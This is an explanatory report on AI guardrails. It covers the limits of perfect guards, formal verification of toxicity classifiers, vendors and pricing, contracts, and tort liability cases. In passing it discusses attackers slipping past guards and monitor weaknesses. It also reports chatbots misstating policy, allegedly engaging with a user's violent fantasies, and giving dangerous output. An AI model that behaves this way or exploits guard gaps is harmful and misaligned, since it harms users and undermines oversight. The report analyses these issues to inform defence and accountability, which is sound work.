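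In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A policy is *decidable* if an algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program only has to search the text for each one. According to the theorem, if a model can output any text, a guard that makes no errors exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

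If an algorithm can decide the policy, it can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. To prove the other, suppose a guard makes no errors. It checks each output together with the prompt that led to it. To decide whether the policy forbids a particular text, we run the model on every possible prompt, with every possible setting of its random choices, until it outputs that text. This search must end, because the model can output any text. We then give the prompt and the text to the guard. This procedure is an algorithm that decides the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, the guard can't exist.

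A guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and have a perfect guard. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

One undecidable policy is a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files. Suppose an algorithm could recognise all such programs. We could take any program that leaves the files alone and add an instruction to delete them when it finishes. The new program would break the rule only if the original eventually finished, so we could use the algorithm to determine whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

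Amer and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show a perfect guard is impossible for real chatbots, which have a maximum answer length and so can't output every text. Because the number of possible answers is finite, a table with the right verdict for each one would, in principle, be a perfect guard. Nobody could write out that table, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible answers that are 1,000 tokens long. The theorem doesn't rule out a more practical design for such a model, but it doesn't provide one either.

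The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, because even infinitely many errors can fall on texts that almost nobody will ever write. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks fewer than one permitted answer in a million, although no general method can find such a guard for every undecidable policy. A vendor therefore can't blame a 17% miss rate on the theorem.

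A low average error rate is less reassuring when attackers are looking for the exceptions, and determined attackers do sometimes defeat guards. Suppose a share α of all requests come from attackers, each of these requests gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least α·σ·λ, even if the guard almost never makes a mistake in ordinary use. If one request in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and causes a loss of $10 million each time, the expected loss is 50 cents per request, or $5 million a day for a service that handles 10 million requests a day.

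Some rules about actions avoid the problem. No algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever delete files, but a monitor can wait until the program tries to delete something and stop it then. This works without error if someone can list the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can observe and stop every one of them. In Ray's example of an email and payments assistant, a monitor can enforce the daily cap on transfers this way, but not the rule against emailing private information, because whether an email breaks that rule depends on what it contains.

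For many guards, an unclear policy is a more pressing limit than undecidability. The theorem assumes that the policy specifies exactly which texts it forbids, but people who label hate speech often disagree about what counts. No guard can perfectly enforce a policy that its own writers would apply differently from one another. Amer and colleagues add that even perfect enforcement would not show that the policy was good, since a permitted answer that the guard blocks could contain a warning somebody needs.

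### What can formal verification prove about a guard?

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, instead of testing it on examples. Such a set is hard to define for language, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by defining the set in terms of a classifier's activations. They describe their work as the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers.

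Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier computes its score from its last activations with the same formula as a linear probe, sigmoid(w·h + b). The researchers put 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting activations, extending from the lowest value to the highest in each direction. They then calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier will flag every point in the box.

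A simplified example with two activations shows how this can fail. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, the constant is zero and the threshold is 0.5. One toxic text has activations 1 and −1, which give a score of 0.79, and another has 3 and 2, which give 0.80. The classifier flags both. But the box around them also contains the point with activations 1 and 2, where the total is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and the score is 0.45. The classifier would not flag a text with those activations, if one exists.

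For all three classifiers, every box that Kezins and colleagues tested contained points like this, which they call "safety holes". They can't turn a point back into a text, so the proof doesn't show that someone could write a toxic message that gets through. Some of the boxes also matched toxic text poorly. In a separate check, a single box for the Llama classifier, built from 9,900 toxic texts, contained only 23 of 100 new ones.

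A second method gives a probability instead of a guarantee. Kezins and colleagues modelled the activations of toxic texts as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, then calculated coverage, the probability that a point from that mixture scores above the threshold. They report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms. A much more cautious threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100%.

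If a box had passed, the proof would have covered only the classifier's final step. It would not have shown that the activations of new toxic messages fall inside the box, or how often the classifier raises false alarms, since a classifier that flagged everything would also pass. The results also come only from classifiers that the researchers trained themselves for one kind of harm. Such formal verification can reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, but it is still far from the proof that made Sha's sorting checker trustworthy.

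### Do guards make people less careful?

A guard can also change how the people who use it behave. A programmer who knows that a guard checks every command may stop reading them, and someone whose phone warns about scams may take the lack of a warning as proof that a caller is honest.

Complacency could do the most damage among people who were already doing the job well. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the guard missed 11%, so testers who relied on the guard completely would still be much safer than testers working alone. But if an expert who misses only 5% stops checking because she has the same guard, the misses rise to 11%. If she keeps checking as carefully as before, and her errors are independent of the guard's, the misses fall to about 0.6%.

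Research on automation suggests that some complacency is likely. Amer and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which described how automated systems can leave their operators with difficult tasks and too little support. They also cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that confidence caused the lower effort.

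Neither of those studies was about guards. Anthropic's experiment doesn't measure complacency either. Its testers approved commands without a guard, so their lower catch rate in long sessions can't show overreliance on one. Yan's experiment with everyday tasks comes closer, because one group saw only the actions that a language model had flagged. These participants did no better than people who saw every action, which suggests that the flags did not make them more alert. The experiment doesn't show what people do when a guard tells them that something is safe.

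In some workplaces, the realistic alternative to a guard is no check at all. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. For those engineers, a guard that misses some dangerous commands is an improvement even if they never read another command themselves.

Interface design can help where people still need to check. Amer and colleagues cite experiments on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a decision before they accept a machine's answer. It reduced overreliance, but it made the system less pleasant to use and helped some people more than others. Amer and colleagues also argue that a human overseer needs enough information, time and authority to refuse. A firm could measure complacency among its staff by planting harmless copies of commands that the guard misses, then comparing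 how many the staff catch with the guard on and off.

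## Who sells guardrails, and what does a buyer get?

Most companies that offer a chatbot or an agent don't build their own guardrails. They can use the ones that come with the model, rent them from a cloud platform, buy them from a security or compliance firm, or download an open model and run it themselves. The choice affects the price, who receives users' messages, and how much of the policy the buyer can write.

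### Four kinds of supplier

OpenAI gives developers who use its models a free guard. It scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 fixed categories, such as harassment and instructions for self-harm, and it scores images in some of those categories. A developer can request the scores together with a chatbot's answer. The messages go to OpenAI, which already has them if its own model wrote the answer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block messages automatically, so developers still have to write the code that acts on the scores. OpenAI allows 5,000 requests a day on the free tier.

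Cloud platforms give the buyer more choice. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists its filters separately on its price page, *Amazon Bedrock*. A filter for harmful content costs $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, and so does a filter for topics the buyer wants to ban. Filters for particular words are free. According to AWS's European price page, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, the filters also work with models from OpenAI and Google. The content filter costs about €0.26 there. A firm that uses AWS filters with a Google model sends its customers' messages to both companies.

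Google's guard also works with other companies' models, and buyers can adjust its confidence thresholds. It costs $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*. Microsoft lets buyers upload examples to train its guard on their own categories, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, puts its guard in a gateway that all traffic between the application and the model passes through. The buyer decides whether to check users' messages, the model's answers or both, and whether to ignore, flag or block each category of hazard. The guard is Meta's Llama Guard 3, according to Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*. The gateway also logs messages and answers, which helps with audits but creates another store of private conversations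 to protect.

F5, a security firm, sells a platform that customers can run in a public cloud, in their own data centre, or on a network with no outside connection. This suits a hospital or bank that can't send records elsewhere. Vendors usually negotiate the price of large security products like this, so buyers can't easily compare it with the prices of the cloud platforms.

An open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is free to download. The buyer writes the whole policy and can keep all messages on its own machines, but must pay for those machines and the staff to run the model. Firms that want to write their own policy without running their own machines can use the same model through AWS, which charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the smaller version.

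### What 1,000 conversations cost

AWS gives the example of a support chatbot that handles 1,000 queries an hour, with an average question of 200 characters and an average answer of 1,500. Each exchange counts as three text units. The table applies other suppliers' prices to the same hour of traffic:

| Guard | Cost per 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free |
| Google's Model Armor | about $0.04 |
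| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters), rented from AWS | about $0.14 |
| AWS content filter | $0.45 |
| AWS content filter and banned topics | $0.90 |
| Microsoft's text guard | $1.14 |

The Google and gpt-oss-safeguard figures assume four characters per token. For gpt-oss-safeguard, they also assume a 1,000-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning per verdict. The Microsoft figure uses a rate of $0.38 per 1,000 text records, given by Turbo360, a company that sells cost-management software. The costs exclude free monthly allowances. The guards also check for different things, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value.

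AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced price cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for banned topics. Before those cuts, the $0.90 in the table would have been $5.25.

At today's prices, human review of flagged exchanges costs more than the guard itself. The chatbot in AWS's example has 24,000 exchanges a day, and checking them with both filters costs $21.60. If the guard flags 1% of them, someone has to read 240 exchanges, which takes four hours and costs $80 at $20 an hour. A guard that flags only 0.1% would cut the review cost to $8. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay several times more for a guard with fewer false alarms, as long as it doesn't also miss more of the exchanges it should flag.

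Running an open model in-house rarely saves money at this scale, so privacy is the better reason to do it. A graphics chip rented at $2 an hour would cost 14 times as much as the hosted version of gpt-oss-safeguard for the same traffic.

### A shop buys a guard

Suppose the shop whose chatbot misstated the returns period buys AWS's guard and has the same traffic as AWS's example. The shop's policy forbids abuse, medical advice about the vitamins it sells, disclosing card numbers, and false statements about returns. The content filter covers abuse, and the shop adds medical advice as a banned topic. A free pattern filter can find card numbers.

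For questions about returns, the shop needs to check each answer against its policy document. AWS charges $0.10 per 1,000 text units for this and counts the document as well as the question and answer. With a 5,000-character document, each exchange uses seven units, so 1,000 exchanges cost $0.70. If the shop sends only the relevant 300-character paragraph, the cost falls to $0.20.

Next, the shop runs the guard for two weeks without letting it block anything. Staff label a sample of the 336,000 exchanges, including some that the guard passed, and set the thresholds based on how much harm each kind of error would do. Medical emergencies will be rare in the sample, so staff also write some test cases for them. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal can trigger a false alarm because it mentions the harmful thing it refuses. If this happens with the shop's guard, it could replace a good answer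 with an error message.

The shop also has to decide what happens when the guard isn't working. Engineers say that a system *fails open* if it then lets everything through and *fails closed* if it blocks everything. The shop might fail open for questions about opening hours and closed for refunds. Its programmers have to write this rule explicitly. OpenAI's service can return an error where the scores should be, and a carelessly written program could treat the content as safe because nothing was flagged.

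How much this matters depends on how often the guard is unavailable. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and the shop has about 720 exchanges in that time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, aims for 99.99% availability on its own platform, according to Daily Tribune's *Palo Alto buys Portkey* (2026). At that level, about 72 exchanges a month would fall during downtime.

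A slow guard can keep customers waiting. OpenAI's scores arrive only when the answer is complete, and Bifrost, a gateway that can connect to AWS's guard, holds back a streamed answer until it is finished so the guard can check it. The shop should set a time limit, perhaps two seconds, after which it treats the guard as down.

Finally, somebody has to review what the guardrail flags. In one of Turbo360's examples, an online school holds back students' posts that score above a threshold until a person has reviewed them, and tells the student. This works only if a named person has time to do the reviews and someone else covers weekends. At the shop, that person should also be able to get a threshold changed, or the same false alarms will recur every day.

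The buyer's work continues after launch because the guardrail changes. AWS applies updates automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. OpenAI warns that developers may need to recalibrate thresholds based on its scores after an upgrade, though it also offers a dated version of the model that stays the same. The shop could keep 300 labelled exchanges and run them through the two main filters every week, which would cost about 27 cents per run at AWS's prices.

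### Security companies buy the start-ups

Many of the firms that specialised in guarding AI now belong to larger security companies, or soon will. These are some of the deals with a known or reported price:

| Announced | Buyer | Firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million (estimate) |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | $400 million (reported) |
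| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million (reported) |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | about $700 million |

F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million (Chowdhry, 2025, *F5 To Buy CalypsoAI In $180 Million Deal*), and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera for $300 million (Ynetnews, *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*). The Ynetnews article also lists three similar purchases by other security companies. In 2026, Proofpoint bought Acuvity in February (Help Net Security, 2026, *Proofpoint acquires Acuvity to secure AI and agent-driven workflows*), and Fortinet's deal for Virtue AI followed in August (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*). Palo Alto Networks is buying Portkey and will make Portkey's gateway part of its own AI security product.

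The acquirers mostly say that customers want everything from one supplier. Check Point promised "a full AI security stack", and F5 (2025) promised "the most complete solution" for securing AI models in use. F5 gave a more specific reason for buying Zenity. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) quotes F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, as saying that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action." F5's products can block traffic between an agent and its tools, but they lack information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. Zenity's products have that information, but they can block an action only where the agent's platform allows it. The argument is plausible, since Claude Code's guard did badly in an outside test partly because it lacked information about who owned what.

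Consolidation could make it harder to get an independent opinion of a guard. CrowdStrike sells a guardrail product called Falcon Guardian. Dreadnode tests AI systems for weaknesses, and Fiddler monitors agents and records what they do. Once CrowdStrike buys both companies, it will sell the guard, the test and the records. According to Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*, Dreadnode's findings will feed into Falcon Guardian as recommended policies. Customers benefit if that fixes weaknesses sooner, but they should still have someone else test the guard.

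Security companies also work with the developers whose models they guard. CrowdStrike has built Falcon Guardian into one of Anthropic's products and connected it to AWS's guardrails. Such partnerships give a security company access that an outsider wouldn't have. They also give CrowdStrike a reason to keep quiet about its partners' failings, though there is no evidence that it has. Developers are buying security firms too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) for October reports that Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, which protects sensitive data while AI systems process it.

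With fewer suppliers, more companies' guardrails would also miss the same things. Counting brands can understate this risk, because different products may contain the same model. A firm that runs Llama Guard itself and then adds Cloudflare's gateway may be checking everything twice with the same model. Buyers who want a second layer can check for this by asking each supplier which model it uses.

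Some start-ups are still independent. HiddenLayer, for example, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). A new owner doesn't always change the product. When the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, it described the technology as vendor-neutral and said that existing products and support would stay the same (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*). Customers can enforce that promise only if it is in their contract.

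Buyers have reason to be sceptical of the market figures that accompany these deals. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CrowdStrike's planned $43.9 billion purchase of Zscaler, a cloud security firm, should expand its "total addressable market", the sales it would make if every possible customer bought from it, by more than $185 billion. The figure helps to justify a very high price to shareholders, but it is not a forecast of what anyone will spend on guardrails. Similar scepticism applies to Enkrypt AI's claim that 73% of the 25,000 servers it scanned had vulnerabilities, because the firm sells the remedy.

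### Can a guardrail enforce the law?

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that companies expect too much legal protection from guardrails. All three work for Luminos.AI, which sells a rival product. They describe guardrails as general filters that look for clear, predefined kinds of bad content, while legal trouble usually comes from context. A chatbot can give misleading financial advice or treat one group worse than another without using a banned word. They want legal teams to ask which risks the guardrails don't cover, what evidence shows that they work, and what happens when they fail.

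Their description is out of date for guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which apply whatever policy the operator writes. But they are right about discrimination even for those guards. Suppose a recruitment chatbot invites 60 of every 100 men to an interview and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. Each message is polite and gives a sensible reason, so a guard that reads one conversation at a time would pass all 200 conversations. Someone can see the pattern only by comparing outcomes across applicants, which is closer to the work of the auditors the Etzionis proposed.

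Suppliers say they already turn legal requirements into controls. Anaconda says that Enkrypt AI does this with the EU's AI Act, industry-specific rules and an American government framework for managing AI risk. A guard's logs can also help a company show a regulator what it did. A guard may be able to apply a precise rule exactly. For example, AWS sells "Automated Reasoning checks", which translate a document into logical rules and test whether an answer is consistent with them.

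A rule such as "Returns are allowed within 30 days" translates well into logic, but "Take reasonable care" doesn't, because a court decides what was reasonable from all the facts of a case. The suppliers therefore have a good case about narrow rules, and Burt and colleagues have a good case about broad standards. AWS goes too far when it advertises "provably truthful responses", since the proof covers only agreement with the rules, which may be out of date.

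### AI supervisors for professional work

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers have duties to their clients that go beyond avoiding harmful content. Norm Ai (2025), which sells AI agents for regulatory work, and Stanford's CodeX centre proposed "supervisory agents" that could check AI systems against those duties and call in a professional when needed. California's state bar had already published guidance on how lawyers should use generative AI, but Norm Ai argues that such guidance leaves open how to put the duties into practice.

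Norm Ai's example is a chatbot that answers questions about one area of regulation. One supervisory agent sends a question and the chatbot's answer to a human lawyer for review if it decides the question falls outside that area. A second agent ends the conversation if it suspects an attack, and a third ends it if it is at least moderately confident that the user has entered personal data. The screen shows whether a person or an AI wrote each answer. Norm Ai connects this disclosure to a lawyer's duty to tell clients about the use of AI.

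Sending a case to a lawyer partly answers Burt and colleagues' objection, because the lawyer can apply a legal standard that a filter can't. But in this example the lawyer sees only questions outside the chatbot's area, so a wrong answer to a question inside that area goes straight to the user. The rule on personal data would also be impractical in ordinary legal practice, since someone who wants advice about their dismissal can hardly explain it without personal details. Norm Ai presents the example as a simple illustration and reports no error rates.

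### What a contract promises

When a guard fails, the contract determines how much the buyer can recover from the supplier. A *warranty* is a promise about the product, such as a maximum miss rate on an agreed test. A *disclaimer* rules out any promise the contract doesn't state. A *liability cap* limits how much the supplier has to pay. In an *indemnity*, one side agrees to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

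Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees, which would be zero for a free guard. At $0.90 an hour, the shop would pay AWS $7,884 a year. If the guard let through a false offer to 1,000 customers and honouring it cost $30 each, the shop would lose $30,000. Under such a cap, it could recover at most about a quarter of that, even if it proved the supplier was at fault.

One of the biggest builders of AI agents has gone further by updating its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. Those terms cover the AI that does the work, but a buyer should look for similar wording in the guard's contract. If both contracts contain it, the shop can't claim from either supplier.

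Suppliers have a reasonable argument for limiting their promises. The buyer writes the policy, sets the thresholds and supplies the traffic, and the same guard can do well on one set of messages and badly on another. Prices are also too low to include insurance. In another of AWS's examples, a healthcare company pays $6.80 to check the treatment recommendations for 5,000 patients a month against medical guidelines, which is too little for any supplier to cover medical claims.

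A buyer with some bargaining power could still ask for promises about things the supplier controls, such as a minimum uptime, notice before each update, and a refund if the guard falls below an agreed score on the buyer's own test set. All of these terms apply only between the shop and its suppliers, and a customer harmed by the chatbot has not signed them.

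## Who is liable when a guardrail is missing, fails or is ignored?

A customer who has no contract with a guard's supplier can still sue under *tort law*, the rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. In the United States, these rules come mostly from state laws and past court decisions, few of which concern AI. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 40 suits against AI companies by early September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in one week of October. Many of these cases are at an early stage, so much of what the public knows about them is only alleged.

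### When there is no guardrail

Suppose a hardware shop puts a chatbot on its website without a guardrail. A customer asks how to clear a drain, the chatbot tells him to combine two products that give off a toxic gas, and the gas damages his lungs. To win a *negligence* claim, he has to prove four things:

- **Duty**: the shop had to take reasonable care to protect people like him.
- **Breach**: a reasonable shop would have used a guardrail.
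- **Causation**: the guardrail would have prevented the injury.
- **Harm**: he suffered damage that the law compensates.

Breach often comes down to cost. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable to expect if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

cost of the precaution < reduction in probability × size of the harm

If a guard costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million harm from 3% to 1%, it prevents an average of 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000 of harm a year. A firm that left it out would struggle to call that decision reasonable. But if the guard's false alarms did more than $200,000 of damage a year, the firm could justify leaving it out. It could also justify not buying a second guard that cost the same but cut the risk only from 1% to 0.5%, because this would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm a year.

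The same figures matter for causation, because a claimant usually has to prove that the lack of a guard more likely than not caused the harm. The harm happens three times as often without the guard as with it, so the guard would have prevented two in three cases. If the guard cut the risk only from 3% to 2%, it would have prevented one in three, and the customer could lose on causation even if the guard was so cheap that the shop was careless not to buy it.

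Courts are wary of deciding a case on percentages alone. Chatbots allow better evidence, because an expert can run a guard on the logged conversation and see whether it flags the answer. To be fair to the shop, the expert should use a guard that was on sale at the time, with a threshold that a reasonable shop would have chosen.

The shop might reply that no other hardware shop uses a guard. In an ordinary negligence case, this would help the shop but wouldn't settle the matter. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm, Judge Hand held the owners liable for not carrying radios, although few tug owners supplied them. Custom gives doctors and lawyers more protection. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that juries in malpractice cases may ask only whether the professional departed from customary practice. If courts applied that standard to AI developers, it would protect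 them when they had all left out the same guardrail.

Choi would not apply it to them yet. For now he prefers *strict liability*, under which a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. One of his reasons is that society doesn't depend on AI as it does on medicine. That was easier to argue in 2024 than it is now, when so many people use ChatGPT.

### The missing guardrail as a design defect

The customer could also claim that the chatbot is a defective product. In many American states, he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The same chatbot with a guard could be that design, if the guard was available, affordable and not so strict that it ruined the product. This claim concerns the product itself rather than the firm's conduct, but it involves much the same comparison of costs and benefits.

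*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of this argument. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the service's chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. According to Observer, she treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design rather than the content it produced. The alleged defects included missing safeguards, such as age checks and ways to report problems and exclude indecent content.

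The judge also found that the defendants could owe users a duty of care, because they had created the risk by releasing the app, could foresee the harm and could reduce it. This reasoning would apply to most companies that offer a chatbot to the public and can still change it.

The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Dinçer (2025), in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, reports that the judge allowed all but one of the claims to proceed and placed the chatbot's output outside the First Amendment. Dinçer, who works for an organisation that helped bring the suit, slightly overstates the second point. The judge wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech *at that stage*, so the defendants could raise the argument again.

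The case settled in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the mother had proved her allegations. The judge's refusal to dismiss her claims means only that they could succeed if she proved those allegations. No appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning, so other courts may follow it but don't have to.

People who never used the product can make similar claims. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that an AI chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she sued only the chatbot's creator, not those users, and that her claims include design defect and failure to warn. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would write such product claims into federal law and extend liability to deployers who misuse an AI system.

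Section 230, a US law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. Loughran and Jones, in *Artificial intelligence on trial*, found that AI companies have generally not raised it as a defense when sued, probably because their systems help to create the content.

### When a guard fails

Now suppose the hardware shop did have a guard, and the guard missed the dangerous answer. The miss alone doesn't prove negligence, because every available guard misses something. The customer has to show that someone chose, tested, configured or maintained the guard carelessly, or that the product was defective. Three firms could be responsible:

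| Firm | What the customer might argue | What the firm might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the chatbot's model | The model gave dangerous advice that training should have prevented | The shop chose how to use the model and ignored its instructions |
| Deployer (the shop) | It set the threshold too high or never tested the guard | It followed the vendor's advice and tested the guard properly |
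| Guard vendor | The guard had a defect, or an update made it worse | It disclosed the miss rate, and the shop wrote the policy |

The deployer is the easiest party to sue because the customer dealt with it directly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, which was not the airline's policy. According to Dickinson Wright, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

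The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known to trust one part of the website over another. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A guard that checked answers against the airline's policy page might have caught the mistake. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the principle isn't new, since a company is also responsible for false statements in its brochures.

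A model's developer may be liable as the maker of a component. Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that the language model behind it was built at Google and ran on Google's servers. According to Loughran and Jones, the court found these allegations enough to treat Google as an alleged component maker, largely because Garcia claimed that the model itself made the app defective. A developer whose model is used in thousands of other firms' products could face suits over any of them.

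A guard can be a component too. If it missed a harmful answer, its vendor would probably say that the chatbot was still safer with it. A brake manufacturer can't use this argument when its brakes fail, although a car with bad brakes is safer than one with none. But drivers expect brakes to work every time, and a guard vendor may have told the shop that its product misses 10% of harmful answers. If the shop knew this and still relied on the guard alone, the shop seems more at fault than the vendor.

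The vendor might also be sued for performing a safety service negligently. Under a widely followed American rule, a firm that undertakes to protect other people on a client's behalf must do so with reasonable care. If it doesn't, it can be liable to them for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger, if it took over a duty that the client owed them, or if someone relied on it. For instance, an update might disable the guard's category for dangerous household advice. If the shop had stopped checking such answers itself because it trusted the guard, the customer would have a fairly strong claim. Courts would still have to decide whether selling access to a general-purpose guard counts as undertaking to protect other people.

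Federal law may offer another route in some cases. Dickinson Wright cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court let a job applicant pursue the theory that the vendor of an AI hiring system was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. That theory wouldn't help the customer with damaged lungs, but the case shows that a vendor can't assume only its client will be liable.

### Money, contracts and the person who clicked "approve"

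It is much harder to recover damages when the only loss is money. American courts generally don't let strangers recover purely financial loss in negligence or product liability, partly because one mistake could otherwise make a firm liable to an unlimited number of people. A plumber who goes unpaid because a guard missed a fraudulent transfer probably can't sue the guard's vendor, however careless the vendor was. One of the main exceptions is for people who reasonably rely on false information they were given, which is how the Air Canada passenger recovered his money. Many of the errors that guards are supposed to stop cause only financial loss, so guard vendors may rarely have to pay anyone except their own customers.

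Contracts divide the cost among the firms but don't bind an injured outsider. Suppose a jury awards the customer $1 million and assigns half the fault to the shop, 30% to the developer and 20% to the guard vendor. In some states he can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that firm then has to recover the others' shares. If the vendor's contract caps its liability to the shop at $8,000, the customer can still claim against the vendor, because he never agreed to the cap. Observer adds that a supplier's indemnity doesn't prevent a lawsuit.

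A firm may also try to blame the person who was supposed to supervise the AI. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, warns that a "human in the loop" can shield an AI's creator from liability, because defendants have long been able to reduce or defeat claims by pointing to human error. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so a click on "approve" hardly proves that the user accepted the risk. A court should ask whether the approval request gave the user a realistic chance to notice the danger.

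### When someone ignores a flag

A guard that flags a danger creates a record that can help prove the firm knew about the danger. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes a suit against Google over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted or suspended it.

Adam Raine's parents make a similar allegation against OpenAI. They say in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. According to Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged Adam to seek help, that he had a history of depression, and that he had got around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson,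 replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The case was then heading for a jury trial.

OpenAI's point about the safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because product liability often covers misuse that the maker could foresee, and a maker can easily foresee that a distressed teenager will test a safeguard. The encouragement to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, because it suggests part of the protection worked.

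A single flag is weak evidence, because most flags can be false when harm is rare. Dozens of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, and so is a human reviewer's conclusion. If the firm knew of the danger and did nothing, a jury may also find that it acted recklessly, which can lead to *punitive damages*, an extra sum meant to punish.

### Tumbler Ridge

The most important dispute over an ignored flag concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home and six people at a school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Victims, families, the province and the local school district have brought 41 suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge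 shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

The main facts have very different standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's systems flagged the account in June 2025, and OpenAI banned it without telling the police | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting | OpenAI's account |
| Staff who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian police | Alleged; OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold |
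| The team responsible for public relations overruled them | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
| ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies | Alleged |

NPR reports that Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. An apology isn't an admission that the law required an alert.

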